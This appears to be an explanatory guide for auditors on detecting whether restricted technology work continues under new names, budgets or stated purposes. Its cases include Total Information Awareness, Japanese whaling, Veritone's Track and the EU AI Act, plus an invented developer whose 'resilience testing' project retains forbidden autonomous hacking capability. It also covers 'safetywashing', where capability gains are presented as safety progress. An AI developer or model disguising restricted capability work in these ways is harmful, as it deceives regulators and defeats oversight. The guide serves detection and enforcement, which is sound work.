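# Detecting whether a developer continues restricted capability work under new labels

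## What it means to continue restricted work under a new label

When a government orders an organisation to stop developing or using a technology, the organisation sometimes carries on in another form. Relabelling means continuing the work under a different programme name, sponsor, legal entity or stated purpose. A successor programme is a later programme that continues the substance of an earlier one, whatever its managers call it.

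A restricted capability is one that a law, an order or a binding condition forbids an organisation to develop or use, or allows only on certain terms. In AI, this might be a system that identifies strangers from camera footage, or a model that can break into computer networks by itself. To find out whether such work has really stopped, auditors and regulators can't rely on project names. They have to compare people, money, code and computing before and after the restriction. They also have to remember that much relabelled work is legal, and that organisations often rename projects for ordinary reasons.

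### Kinds of restriction

Where an investigator should look depends on what the restriction covers. A funding ban covers money, so an organisation that finds private money for the same work does not breach it. When the US Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining programme, the text in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) covered "any successor program" but exempted a classified foreign-intelligence programme.

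Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, prohibit specific practices no matter who pays for them. A consent order instead binds a named company, which signs it to settle a case with a regulator. If the company then breaks the order's terms, that is a violation in itself, even where a competitor could lawfully do the same thing.

A licence condition is a restriction attached to a permission. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed the deployment permit of the robotaxi company Waymo to bar it from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways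 after construction zone incidents*, the condition stays until the company shows the DMV that its fixes work.

A research ban would apply to the research itself, before any product exists. The AI examples are still proposals. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The penalties, up to 20 years in prison, would apply to attempts to circumvent the ban as well as to violations. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) works from a draft international agreement under which inspectors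 would monitor "controlled" research and nobody could do "banned" research.

A pause that a company announces differs from a restriction because the company can end it. Waymo voluntarily stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 and restarted them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In November it also took its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. Resuming in Los Angeles would breach the DMV's order, but resuming in Phoenix would not. Anthropic's delay to training its next model is also a pause rather than a restriction. The company may extend the delay itself, and smaller research continues in the meantime, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

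The line between a voluntary promise and a legal restriction is less firm than it used to be. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes a large developer's published safety framework binding, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation. If a company writes a pause, or the conditions for one, into that framework, the state can enforce it. A promise in an essay by the company's chief executive probably does not have the same effect. An investigator who hears that a company "committed" to stop should therefore first find out which document contains the commitment.

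### Four forms of continuation

The simplest case is when the same team continues its work under a new name. In January 2023 Britain's Ministry of Justice began a project to predict who might commit murder, using police and government data. The ministry first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to The Guardian's *UK creating ‘murder prediction’ tool to identify people most likely to kill* (2025). Nobody alleged that a ban was in force, and the change of name is not evidence of wrongdoing. But it does show how a new name can make a project harder for outsiders to recognize, since anyone searching a list of government projects for "homicide" or "prediction" would find the old title and miss the new one.

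The work can also move to another sponsor or legal entity. According to a press report that TeachPrivacy reposted, an office at National Security Agency headquarters took over parts of Total Information Awareness under new names, often on the same contracts. Such a transfer may also change the legal position, since an order that names one company may not bind the company that takes over the work.

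A new stated purpose is harder to judge because it can be partly true. The best-documented case is Japanese whaling. The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and the following season began a research programme called JARPA under a treaty article that exempts killing whales "for purposes of scientific research". Over 18 years, JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with a yearly target of about 850 minke whales, roughly double JARPA's, and added fin and humpback whales.

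In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia challenged Japan's research whaling programme before the International Court of Justice. The court examined whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, not what Japanese officials privately wanted. The research plan overlapped considerably with its predecessor in subjects, objectives and methods, so new objectives could not easily account for the larger catch. Japan kept its target of 850 minke whales even though it took only 103 in the 2012–13 season, and maintained that it could still get meaningful results. The programme had taken about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. By twelve votes to four, the court found that the whaling permits fell outside the exemption for scientific research.

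The court accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research, but found that the research did not justify the size of the hunt. This test is useful in other fields because it needs no proof of bad faith. An investigator can accept the stated new purpose and check whether it would require work of this size and kind. The test is also slow. The judgment came 27 years after the first research plan and covered only the second programme.

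The fourth form keeps the function and changes the technique, so the question is whether the new work does for its users what the restricted work did (functional equivalence). The British murder project illustrates this, although again there was no ban. The ministry already had a tool that uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how likely an offender is to commit a seriously harmful offence within two years. The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023) explains that one aim of the new project was to find out whether more advanced techniques would do better. If a law had banned the older tool by naming its method, the ban would not have covered the newer one, even though both estimate much the same risk.

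It is debatable whether the two do the same thing for their users, because a research pilot and a working tool can have identical code but different functions. The officials wrote that the project was for research only and that nobody would apply its assessments to individuals. *UK: Ministry of Justice secretly developing ‘murder prediction’ system* (2025), by the campaign group Statewatch, points to references to "future operationalisation" in the ministry's documents.

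### Three questions, in order

An investigator should first ask whether the work continued, by checking whether the people, money, code and computing that went into the old programme still go into something like it. The investigator should then ask whether the result is the same capability, judged by what it does, and only after that whether the work is unlawful. Its legality depends on the text of the restriction, specifically its dates, territory, exemptions and the parties it binds.

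Taking these out of order causes mistakes. Someone who starts with the law tends to read the project's official description, find that the restriction doesn't mention it, and stop. Someone who starts with the capability may find a team that built a similar tool independently. The team's work could well breach the restriction, but it isn't relabelling, and proving the breach takes different evidence.

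A developer can continue work on the same capability without doing restricted work. After the November order, Waymo went on testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, as Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The capability is the same, since the tests are presumably meant to get the same driving system back on the freeway. But the testing is lawful because the order covers only driverless vehicles. An auditor who had the test logs but not the wording of the order would see freeway miles accumulating after a freeway ban and might report a breach, which would be a false positive.

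It seems better to keep the second question for what the technology does and leave the wording of the order to the third. One could instead treat supervised driving as a different capability and answer no to the second question as well. The legal result would be the same, but a narrow legal definition would then settle a question of fact, and the investigator would overlook work that would become unlawful as soon as somebody removed the driver.

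### The baseline inventory

Judging whether restricted work has continued under a new label depends on knowing what the organisation was doing when the restriction began. A baseline inventory is a record of its projects, staff, contracts, code and computing use on that day.

Suppose inspectors arrive a year later and find twenty engineers training a model that looks much like the forbidden one. The team may have existed all along, doing work the restriction never covered, it may be new, or it may be the old team under another name. These histories can leave much the same evidence, so without a baseline the inspectors have to rely on people's memories and whatever old documents the organisation chooses to produce. A baseline would let them look up whether the team existed when the baseline was taken, who was in it and what it was running.

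The judges in the whaling case had something close to a baseline, because Japan had drawn up a research plan for each programme and the court could compare the plans species by species. For Total Information Awareness, the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003) had set out the component programmes and their funding some months before the ban. Private AI developers publish nothing comparable. Scher suggests requiring them to keep auditable records, including meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, which inspectors could request and compare with the products the company releases. Scher rates this as easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence.

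The weakness is that the organisation writes the inventory. If it leaves out a project on the first day, that project will be missing from every later comparison, so inspectors need to check a sample against records kept for other purposes, such as payroll or invoices. The inventory also goes out of date. A project that changes its name twice in a year is much easier to follow if someone logged both changes than if inspectors have only the first-day inventory.

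### Who can see the work, and who can compel disclosure

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outside auditors get access to AI developers through bespoke agreements, under which the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The report proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, the top two are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out material deception by the company. This is a serious limit when looking for relabeled work, because the developer may be deceiving the auditor about what a project is for.

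Regulators can compel companies to act, but only within their remit. The California DMV can keep Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways until the company produces evidence, but it has no authority in Phoenix. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries give the state information about what happens inside the company, but the company writes them.

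Journalists and campaigners can compel only public bodies to disclose information, and even then very little. Statewatch's documents on the murder project came from a freedom of information request in September 2023 that named the project. The ministry answered in November with its data protection assessment, a timeline and a data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police. A year later, officials refused most of a similar request, saying that too little had changed since the first answer (Ministry of Justice, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, 2024). A private developer would not have had to answer either request. Outsiders may also not know that a restriction exists. The DMV's order took effect on 11 November but did not become public until the 17th.

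Staff see the most of a developer's work, and although they can't compel the developer to do anything, they can report what they see. An engineer who moves from a closed project to a new one and opens the same code knows something that an auditor might take months to establish. Kodama and Chen note that SB 53 gives special protection to California-based staff who work on risk, while state law protects all California-based employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a statute. But staff often know only their own part of the company, and may never have read the order.

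### A fictional developer

Later numerical examples use Larkfield, an invented AI developer with 500 internal projects. After an investigation, Larkfield signs a consent order that forbids it to develop models capable of breaking into computer systems without human direction, but allows it to find and repair flaws in its own software. On the day the order takes effect, Larkfield files a baseline inventory of all its projects and closes the team that did the forbidden work, but keeps the engineers and chips.

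A year later Larkfield again has 500 projects, but some have new names, some have merged, and people from the closed team now work in many of them. An auditor has to find out whether a few of these projects continue the forbidden work or none do. The auditor also knows that the team that lawfully looks for flaws in Larkfield's own products has hired several of the same engineers and runs much of the same code.

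## Deciding whether the renamed work is still the restricted capability

Larkfield's order forbids models that can break into computer systems without human direction, so its auditor has to test what the models can do. If the order had closed a named programme instead, the auditor would follow that programme's staff and money. The auditor would read code to enforce a ban on one training method, and add up chip hours to enforce a cap on computing. The same twenty engineers could violate one of these wordings while complying with another.

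### Name, technique, function or number

A restriction that names a programme is the easiest kind to write and to check, but it misses the same work under any other name. That is presumably why Congress barred "any successor program" as well as Total Information Awareness itself in 2003. Such a restriction can also block too much, because closing a programme also stops work on any harmless tools its staff were building.

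A restriction based on technique still applies when the work is renamed, but it misses other ways to get the same result. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping", the bulk collection of face pictures from the internet or security cameras. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban doesn't cover bulk collection of voice samples, or collection without AI. But the Commission does apply the ban to a company that gathers faces one group at a time if the result is "functionally the same" as gathering them all at once. Bans on a technique also tend to catch harmless uses of it, such as a shop using face recognition to let staff into the stockroom.

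Defining the restriction by function covers substitutes, but it can also include general-purpose systems that happen to be able to do the forbidden thing. EU lawmakers faced this problem when they banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, because an ordinary image generator may be able to make both. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from marketing a system if its intended purpose is to make such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The regulation's recitals (its explanatory preamble) leave developers free to build the underlying technical capability, so an inspector who finds that capability in a laboratory hasn't yet found a breach.

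A numerical threshold is the most exact of the four, but the number is usually a proxy for the danger. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher general capability score for the language model Llama-3 8B than for Falcon 40B, which has about five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A parameter limit set between their sizes would have stopped only the weaker model. A limit on compute, the amount of processing used to train a model, often counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations), probably does better. In the same study, training compute had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well models hold a conversation, which still leaves many models out of order. Any threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and restrict some large harmless ones.

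### Veritone's Track

Track, a tool built by the US video analytics company Veritone, does part of the job of facial recognition, a restricted capability, by another technique. It finds people in recorded video by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and assembles a timeline of one person's movements across several cameras. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025), Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors began using it in August 2024.

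Veritone argues that Track doesn't use biometric data, a term that many US face recognition laws depend on. The company advertises it as working without personally identifiable information, according to Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes*. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, called it a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of long recordings and denied it was a general surveillance tool. Its chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, hoped it would exonerate some people as well as help police catch others. He also said the idea came from asking how the company could help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces".

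The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that the effect is much the same. Its attorney Nathan Wessler gave the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, and called following that profile from one saved video to the next "pretty equivalent to face recognition". Wessler also questioned the legal premise. "Biometric data" has no clear definition. It generally means things that don't change, such as faces, gait and fingerprints, and body size is hard to classify because it is less permanent than a fingerprint but more permanent than a coat. Unlike face recognition, Track works on footage where no face is visible, so police can search video that they would once have ignored.

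Whether Track is equivalent to face recognition depends on the use. Face recognition can identify a stranger and follow a person from camera to camera. Track, as Veritone demonstrated it, follows people but doesn't identify them, and presumably loses some of them when they change their clothes. Where Track is available, a law meant to stop police from following people around a city has therefore lost much of its effect, though a law meant to prevent wrongful arrests after a mistaken match may have lost less.

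None of this shows a breach. MIT Technology Review couldn't determine whether any police force was using Track in a place with a ban, and the bans it described apply to the police, so Veritone was free to sell a substitute.

### Who runs the search

A ban can also fail because it binds only one of the organisations involved. In 2021 The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 recent bans. In six of the cities, officials acknowledged that police might still get face recognition results through other agencies or private businesses. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempted technology that another government body operates. In Madison, Wisconsin, a police spokesman said that officers could use face recognition provided by businesses.

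The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, believed the same of that city's ban. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed, because the text forbade the police to spend any resources on face recognition, including staff time. In San Francisco, police circulated a photo of a suspect, and a regional intelligence centre not covered by the ban ran a face recognition search and sent back a name. The police said that several officers had already recognised the suspect unaided.

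New Orleans restricted police use of face recognition in 2022. According to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, officers there then spent two years receiving live alerts from 200 cameras that residents and businesses had installed and a nonprofit ran. An investigator could easily show that this was the same capability, since officers were still getting face recognition matches. The dispute is only about whether the ordinance covered a search that somebody else ran.

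Unlike the other cities, Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to businesses open to the public. Industry groups promptly asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. These requests give some idea of how many ordinary uses a broad ban on a technique can prohibit.

### Emotion recognition and fatigue detection in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans several capabilities that a developer might keep developing under another description. Besides face scraping and the newly banned sexual images, these include predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, inferring race or political opinions from biometric data, and, with narrow exceptions, identifying people live in public places for the police. It also bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes.

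The EU's ban on emotion recognition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the amendments of July 2026 left it unchanged. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban's wording means, but the European Commission's non-binding guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data, interpreted broadly to include typing rhythm and posture. On that reading, an employer that infers anger from the way staff type is breaking the law, while one that infers it from the text of their messages is outside this ban. The two systems do much the same thing for a manager, but their status under the ban differs because they use different inputs.

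The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so a system that warns a tired driver to take a break is lawful. The Commission wrote that nobody should escape the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". The health exception does not cover general stress monitoring or systems that look for burnout. An employer may measure stress where it would create a specific danger, such as around hazardous machinery, but may not use the data to judge performance.

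Suppose a company used to sell call centres a camera system that scored how engaged their staff looked, and now sells them a "fatigue monitor". The camera, the facial measurements and even the model may be identical. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that tiredness and pain also show on the face and are easy to mistake for emotions. The think tank also found it unclear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber.

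An investigator could run the old and new systems on the same recordings. A real fatigue score should rise with hours awake. If the new score follows the old engagement score more closely than it follows hours awake, the product probably still measures engagement. The investigator should also find out who receives the score and when. A driver needs a fatigue warning within seconds, so a weekly ranking sent to a manager is hard to explain as accident prevention.

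### The definitions in the Rite Aid order

A consent order can be more specific than a statute because the regulator already knows what the company did. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with unfair practices in its use of face recognition. The FTC's *Stipulated Order* (2023) also records a charge that Rite Aid had not maintained the information security programme required by an earlier order. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

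The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid for five years from using any "Facial Recognition or Analysis System" in its shops or on its retail websites, whether directly or through an intermediary. Because the ban covers analysis as well as recognition, it would apply to a system that claimed to spot shoplifters from their expressions, even if the system identified nobody. Rite Aid may use any other automated biometric system for security or surveillance, but only after it has set up a programme to assess and monitor the risks.

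The FTC defined these systems by their input, output and purpose. The input is any data that depict or describe the physical, biological or behavioural traits of an identifiable person's body. The output may be something such as a match, an alert, a prediction or a list of candidates, and the purpose may be as broad as tracking someone's location without consent. The definition applies whether or not a person helps with the analysis. If Rite Aid installed a tool like Track, it could hardly argue that body size was not biometric. The outright ban probably wouldn't cover the tool, since it doesn't analyse faces, but the tool would still need the risk programme.

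The order also binds Rite Aid's subsidiaries and successors, and it gave the company 45 days to delete the customers' images and any models or algorithms derived from them. To limit false positives, it exempts plain cameras, and also staff identification and medical care if the people concerned consent. Its main gap is that the ban covers deployment and use, so a laboratory project that never reached a shop would apparently not breach it.

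### Capability research described as safety research

All these definitions are hardest to apply when an AI developer describes the continuing work as safety research. The description may well be true, since a team that wants to defend against automated break-ins may need to build a model that can carry them out, and a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. As in the whaling case, the investigator can accept the stated purpose and still check what the work produces.

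Ren and colleagues offered a way to measure part of the problem. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety, and they tested whether safety benchmarks (standard tests of safe behaviour) could be used in that way. They put the scores of their models on a dozen capability benchmarks into a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. A standard technique called principal component analysis then gave them PC₁, the direction along which the models differed most. The capability score of model i was its position along that direction:

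capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Among chat models, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the capability results. The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders, between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, and treated anything under 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 0.62 for the public voting site Chatbot Arena. A developer could therefore raise its "alignment" scores by training a bigger model.

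Later findings are more mixed. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of their own kind. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests) were exceptions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), eight safety benchmarks run on 134 models separated into three distinct abilities, so a single "safety score" may not mean much. By contrast, the measure of how safely models behave as agents in *PropensityBench* (2025) had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general capability.

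The answer also depends heavily on how a benchmark is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which models read records of an AI agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but for the same models, the share of safe records correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. The official score, F1, has a worse problem. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. With π at 0.527, that is 0.69, which beat five of the 21 real models. The team also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they had 18 models.

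An auditor could borrow the relabeling test devised by Desai and colleagues, although they apply it to benchmarks rather than projects. They take the average strength of a benchmark's correlations with tests of the suspected concept and subtract the average strength of its correlations with tests of the concept it claims to measure. A positive result suggests that the label is wrong. With reasoning as the suspected concept, the result for the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, was +0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The results for an over-refusal benchmark, tested against three capability concepts, were between −0.62 and −0.52, which supports its label.

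An auditor could apply the same procedure to a developer's internal "safety" evaluation. The auditor would need results from dozens of models, and the comparison can be misleading when benchmarks share a format. Benchmarks graded by an AI model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did.

A high correlation shows that the evaluation can't distinguish safety work from capability work, but it is little evidence of what a particular team is doing. At Larkfield, the honest defensive team and a covert offensive one would both get better at finding software flaws and would probably score well on the same tests. It would be more useful to check what their models do after finding a flaw and whether a person has to direct them.

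### An equivalence test

An auditor can make a workable comparison between the renamed work and the restricted capability by using the fields in the FTC's order and checking performance and reused parts. The table applies this comparison to Track and to Tern, an invented Larkfield project that the company lists as resilience testing.

| Compare | Question for the auditor | Track against face recognition | Tern against Larkfield's closed project |
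|---|---|---|---|
| Function | What can users do with it that they did with the old system? | Follow a person across recordings, but not name a stranger | Get into a running computer system without human direction |
| Inputs | What does it work from? | Video as before, but bodies and clothing instead of faces | Copies of Larkfield's own servers instead of outside networks |
| Outputs | What does it hand over? | A timeline of sightings | A report on the flaws, plus working access |
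| Performance | How well does it do on the old system's tests? | Unknown | Enters 27 of 50 test systems; the old model entered 30 |
| Intended users | Who receives the results? | Police, as before | The product security team instead of outside customers |
| Reused components | Which code, data or models carried over? | Unknown | Larkfield trained it from the old model |

The rows for function, outputs and performance decide whether the capability is the same, because together they show whether the old users could switch to the new system without losing much. Inputs matter less, since a change of input is often the only difference between a restricted technique and its substitute. Intended users and reused components mostly help with the earlier question of whether the work continued. Two unrelated products can share much of their code, and a team can rebuild a forbidden system from scratch.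 The exception is an order that requires the deletion of derived models, as the FTC's did, because keeping such a model breaches the order whatever the model now does.

Tern is still the restricted capability. It breaks into systems by itself, and a difference of three test systems out of 50 is well within chance. Its new inputs and users don't change that. The auditor should report the capability and leave the question of whether it is unlawful to the regulator or a court, since the order's ban and its allowance for defensive work both seem to apply.

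If Tern instead marked suspicious lines of code, proposed repairs and entered only two of the 50 systems, the auditor should conclude that the capability had not carried over, even if the engineers and the starting model were the same. That conclusion would apply only to the version tested, and only if the auditor had given the model a fair chance to succeed. The auditor can reach only a partial conclusion about Track. It can replace face recognition for following people, but without accuracy figures nobody can tell how well.

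## Budget lines and contractor records

An auditor can run an equivalence test only on a project that already looks suspicious, and Larkfield has 500 projects. Financial records are a good way to shorten the list, because work that continues under a new name still needs funding, and organisations keep these records whether or not anyone has restricted their work. The main tool is a crosswalk, a table that matches old budget lines, projects or teams to the new ones that took over their money or people.

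Total Information Awareness (TIA), the Pentagon data-mining programme that Congress cut off in 2003, is the best case to learn from. The Pentagon published detailed research budgets before and after the ban, a campaign group had obtained a list of contractors, and a magazine later found out where two parts of the programme had gone.

### The last budget before the ban

The investigator starts with the last budget before the restriction and records each line's amount, sponsor, contractor and description. For TIA, that budget is the *Fiscal Year (FY) 2004/FY 2005 Biennial Budget Estimates* (2003), which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published seven months before the ban. DARPA requested $40.4 million for fiscal 2004 under the project code CCC-03, "Asymmetric Systems". Of this, $20.0 million was for TIA itself, a prototype network meant to predict terrorist attacks, and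 $20.4 million was for Genoa II, software to help teams of intelligence analysts work together on complicated problems.

Deciding which budget lines belong to the programme is difficult. For fiscal 2003, the Congressional Research Service found $10 million for the system that carried the TIA name, $110.6 million when it included the components DARPA planned to build into that system, and $137.5 million for everything run by the Information Awareness Office, the DARPA office in charge of the work. All three figures are correct, but an investigator who followed only the line with the TIA name would have missed more than nine-tenths of the money in either of the larger totals.

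The baseline should also record earlier names and codes. A year before, DARPA had budgeted TIA and Genoa II under another code, CCC-01. In May 2003 it replaced "Total" in TIA's name with "Terrorism". DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) explains that the old name had given some people the impression that the system was for compiling dossiers on US citizens.

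DARPA's budget doesn't name the contractors, so the investigator also needs award records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for them under freedom of information law. According to EPIC's *Approved Contractors for BAA-02-08*, which lists 26 approved projects, the consulting firm Hicks & Associates won $19.3 million on 13 December 2002 to build the TIA prototype.

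SAM Daily's *DARPA GENOA II* (2003) reprints a public award notice for Genoa II. The notice lists contract N66001-03-C-8005, worth $7,285,965, awarded to SAIC, a large defence contractor that also owned Hicks. EPIC lists an SAIC award on the same day for $4,643,609. The smaller figure may leave out optional later work, or there may have been two awards. The crosswalk should keep both figures until somebody can explain the difference.

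Contract numbers are useful because they often stay the same when a programme is renamed, but one number can cover more than one programme. In DARPA's (2003) list of its fiscal 2002 contracts, one number covers work for both a brain–machine programme and a biological sensor programme. Supplier names identify a programme even less precisely. The Center for Public Integrity's *Outsourcing Big Brother* (2002) identified at least eight companies working on TIA and put their DARPA contracts since 1997 at $88 million, but that total includes all their work for the agency.

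### What section 8131 stopped

Section 8131 of the 2004 defence appropriations act took effect on 30 September 2003. As printed in the Congressional Record, it barred the government from spending money from "this or any other Act" on TIA. The ban also covered "any successor program", whichever part of the federal government paid for it, and the individual components that DARPA had developed. On its face, this is about as thorough as a funding ban can be, because it would still apply if the program were renamed, moved to a new sponsor or split into parts.

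The exemption for classified intelligence work covered "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". Congress funded these tools through the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the intelligence agencies' joint budget, and described them only in a classified annex. The agencies could deploy them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

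The House and Senate negotiators also ordered DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately, but let some of its projects continue elsewhere in the agency. These were two wargaming projects, a project to detect disease outbreaks early, and a group of projects on speech and translation. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* counted eight continuing projects, for which DARPA had requested $51.2 million, about 30% of its $169 million request for all TIA programmes that year.

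The negotiators declared that the surviving projects were "not components of TIA". Yet in its February budget, DARPA had listed the disease project, a translation project and one of the wargaming projects among the components that would move into TIA as they matured. A technical crosswalk would therefore show them as continuing parts of the old programme, even though they were legally separate from it. Their continuation was lawful because Congress had explicitly allowed it in advance.

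### The next budget

The investigator then looks for each old line in the first budget after the restriction. In DARPA's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2005 Budget Estimates* (2004), the Asymmetric Systems line drops from $20.8 million in fiscal 2003 to zero in 2004. The related Asymmetric Threat line, which had paid for much of the data-mining research, drops from $79.2 million to zero. DARPA attributed both drops to the congressional termination.

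Many other budget lines also change, most of them for innocent reasons. DARPA renamed a project for planning air operations from "Advanced Sensor/Strike Battle Manager" to "JAGUAR", and printed the old name beside the new one. A later Pentagon *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* shows that one large new budget item consists of four projects from an older item, including the translation work. An investigator should record these declared changes first, because they explain much of the list and show how the organisation normally documents a change of name, which makes undocumented changes easier to spot.

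In the 2004 budget, the Asymmetric Systems line is empty, while a classified line close to it, CCC-CLS, went from nothing in fiscal 2003 to $47.8 million in 2004. The two changes appear to match, and it looks as though DARPA moved the banned work behind a classified label.

The older budget makes it unlikely that the classified line took in TIA. DARPA had already planned $56.5 million for that line in February 2003, when it was still requesting money for TIA openly. After the ban the line shrank, and its planned amounts for 2006 to 2009 stayed the same to the nearest thousand dollars. A line that had taken in a $40 million programme would probably have grown. An investigator with only the later budget could easily have reported a false positive.

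On this evidence, the work at DARPA had stopped. But section 8131 covered successors anywhere in the federal government, so the search has to include other sponsors. The most likely are organisations that were already using the tools, since they know what they would lose. DARPA's report to Congress described a test network with its main node at an Army intelligence centre and other nodes elsewhere in the military and the intelligence agencies.

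### Basketball and Topsail

In February 2006, the Washington magazine National Journal (2006) reported that two of the most important parts of TIA had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at the headquarters of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The magazine based its account on documents it had obtained and on unnamed intelligence sources.

The first part was the prototype Hicks was building. After Congress withdrew the money, Hicks executive Brian Sharkey wrote to subcontractors that a new sponsor would let them "continue much of our previous work" under the name "Basketball". Sources told the magazine that the sponsor was ARDA. Another Hicks employee, Marc Swedenburg, reminded staff that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

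Basketball also appeared in a public Defense Department list of agreements for fiscal 2004. According to the National Journal, the list showed that the project had full funding until at least September 2004, and that a research centre run jointly by ARDA and SAIC was testing it. The description, a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system", matched the wording of the 2002 contract documents.

The second part was Genoa II, which intelligence sources said had become "Topsail". The magazine pointed to a $3.7 million Topsail contract that SAIC won in the autumn of 2005. The public notice for that award, SAM Daily's *Next Generation Collaborative Infrastructure* (2005), shows how little information a searcher might have had. It has a new contract number, a new title, a different amount and a different contracting office, the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York. It doesn't include the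 word "Topsail" or any description of the work.

The connection became public three weeks later, when a manager at the laboratory told a trade magazine that the contract was part of its Topsail programme. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SAIC to help Air Force improve technology for intelligence analysis* (2005), an SAIC group in Arlington, Virginia, would do the work. The Genoa II notice of 2003 also gives an SAIC address in Arlington. The Rome laboratory had also been involved in the programme, since its staff were the government contacts for eight of the 26 projects on EPIC's list.

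A shared supplier would have proved little without the emails and sources. In September 2004, Hicks won another DARPA contract, worth $4.7 million. An investigator searching for TIA's old contractor and sponsor would have quickly found it, but the contract was for signalling technology that is hard to intercept (Washington Technology, *SAIC unit wins defense design and demo work*, 2004).

The crosswalk for the whole case looks like this.

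| Before the ban | After the ban | What connects them | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA prototype, built by Hicks | Basketball, paid for by ARDA | Contractor's emails, sources, supplier, repeated phrase | Same work |
| Genoa II, with SAIC as a contractor | Topsail, paid for by ARDA | Sources, supplier, similar description | Same work |
| Wargaming, disease and language projects | Projects that stayed at DARPA | Congress's own list | Same work, openly permitted |
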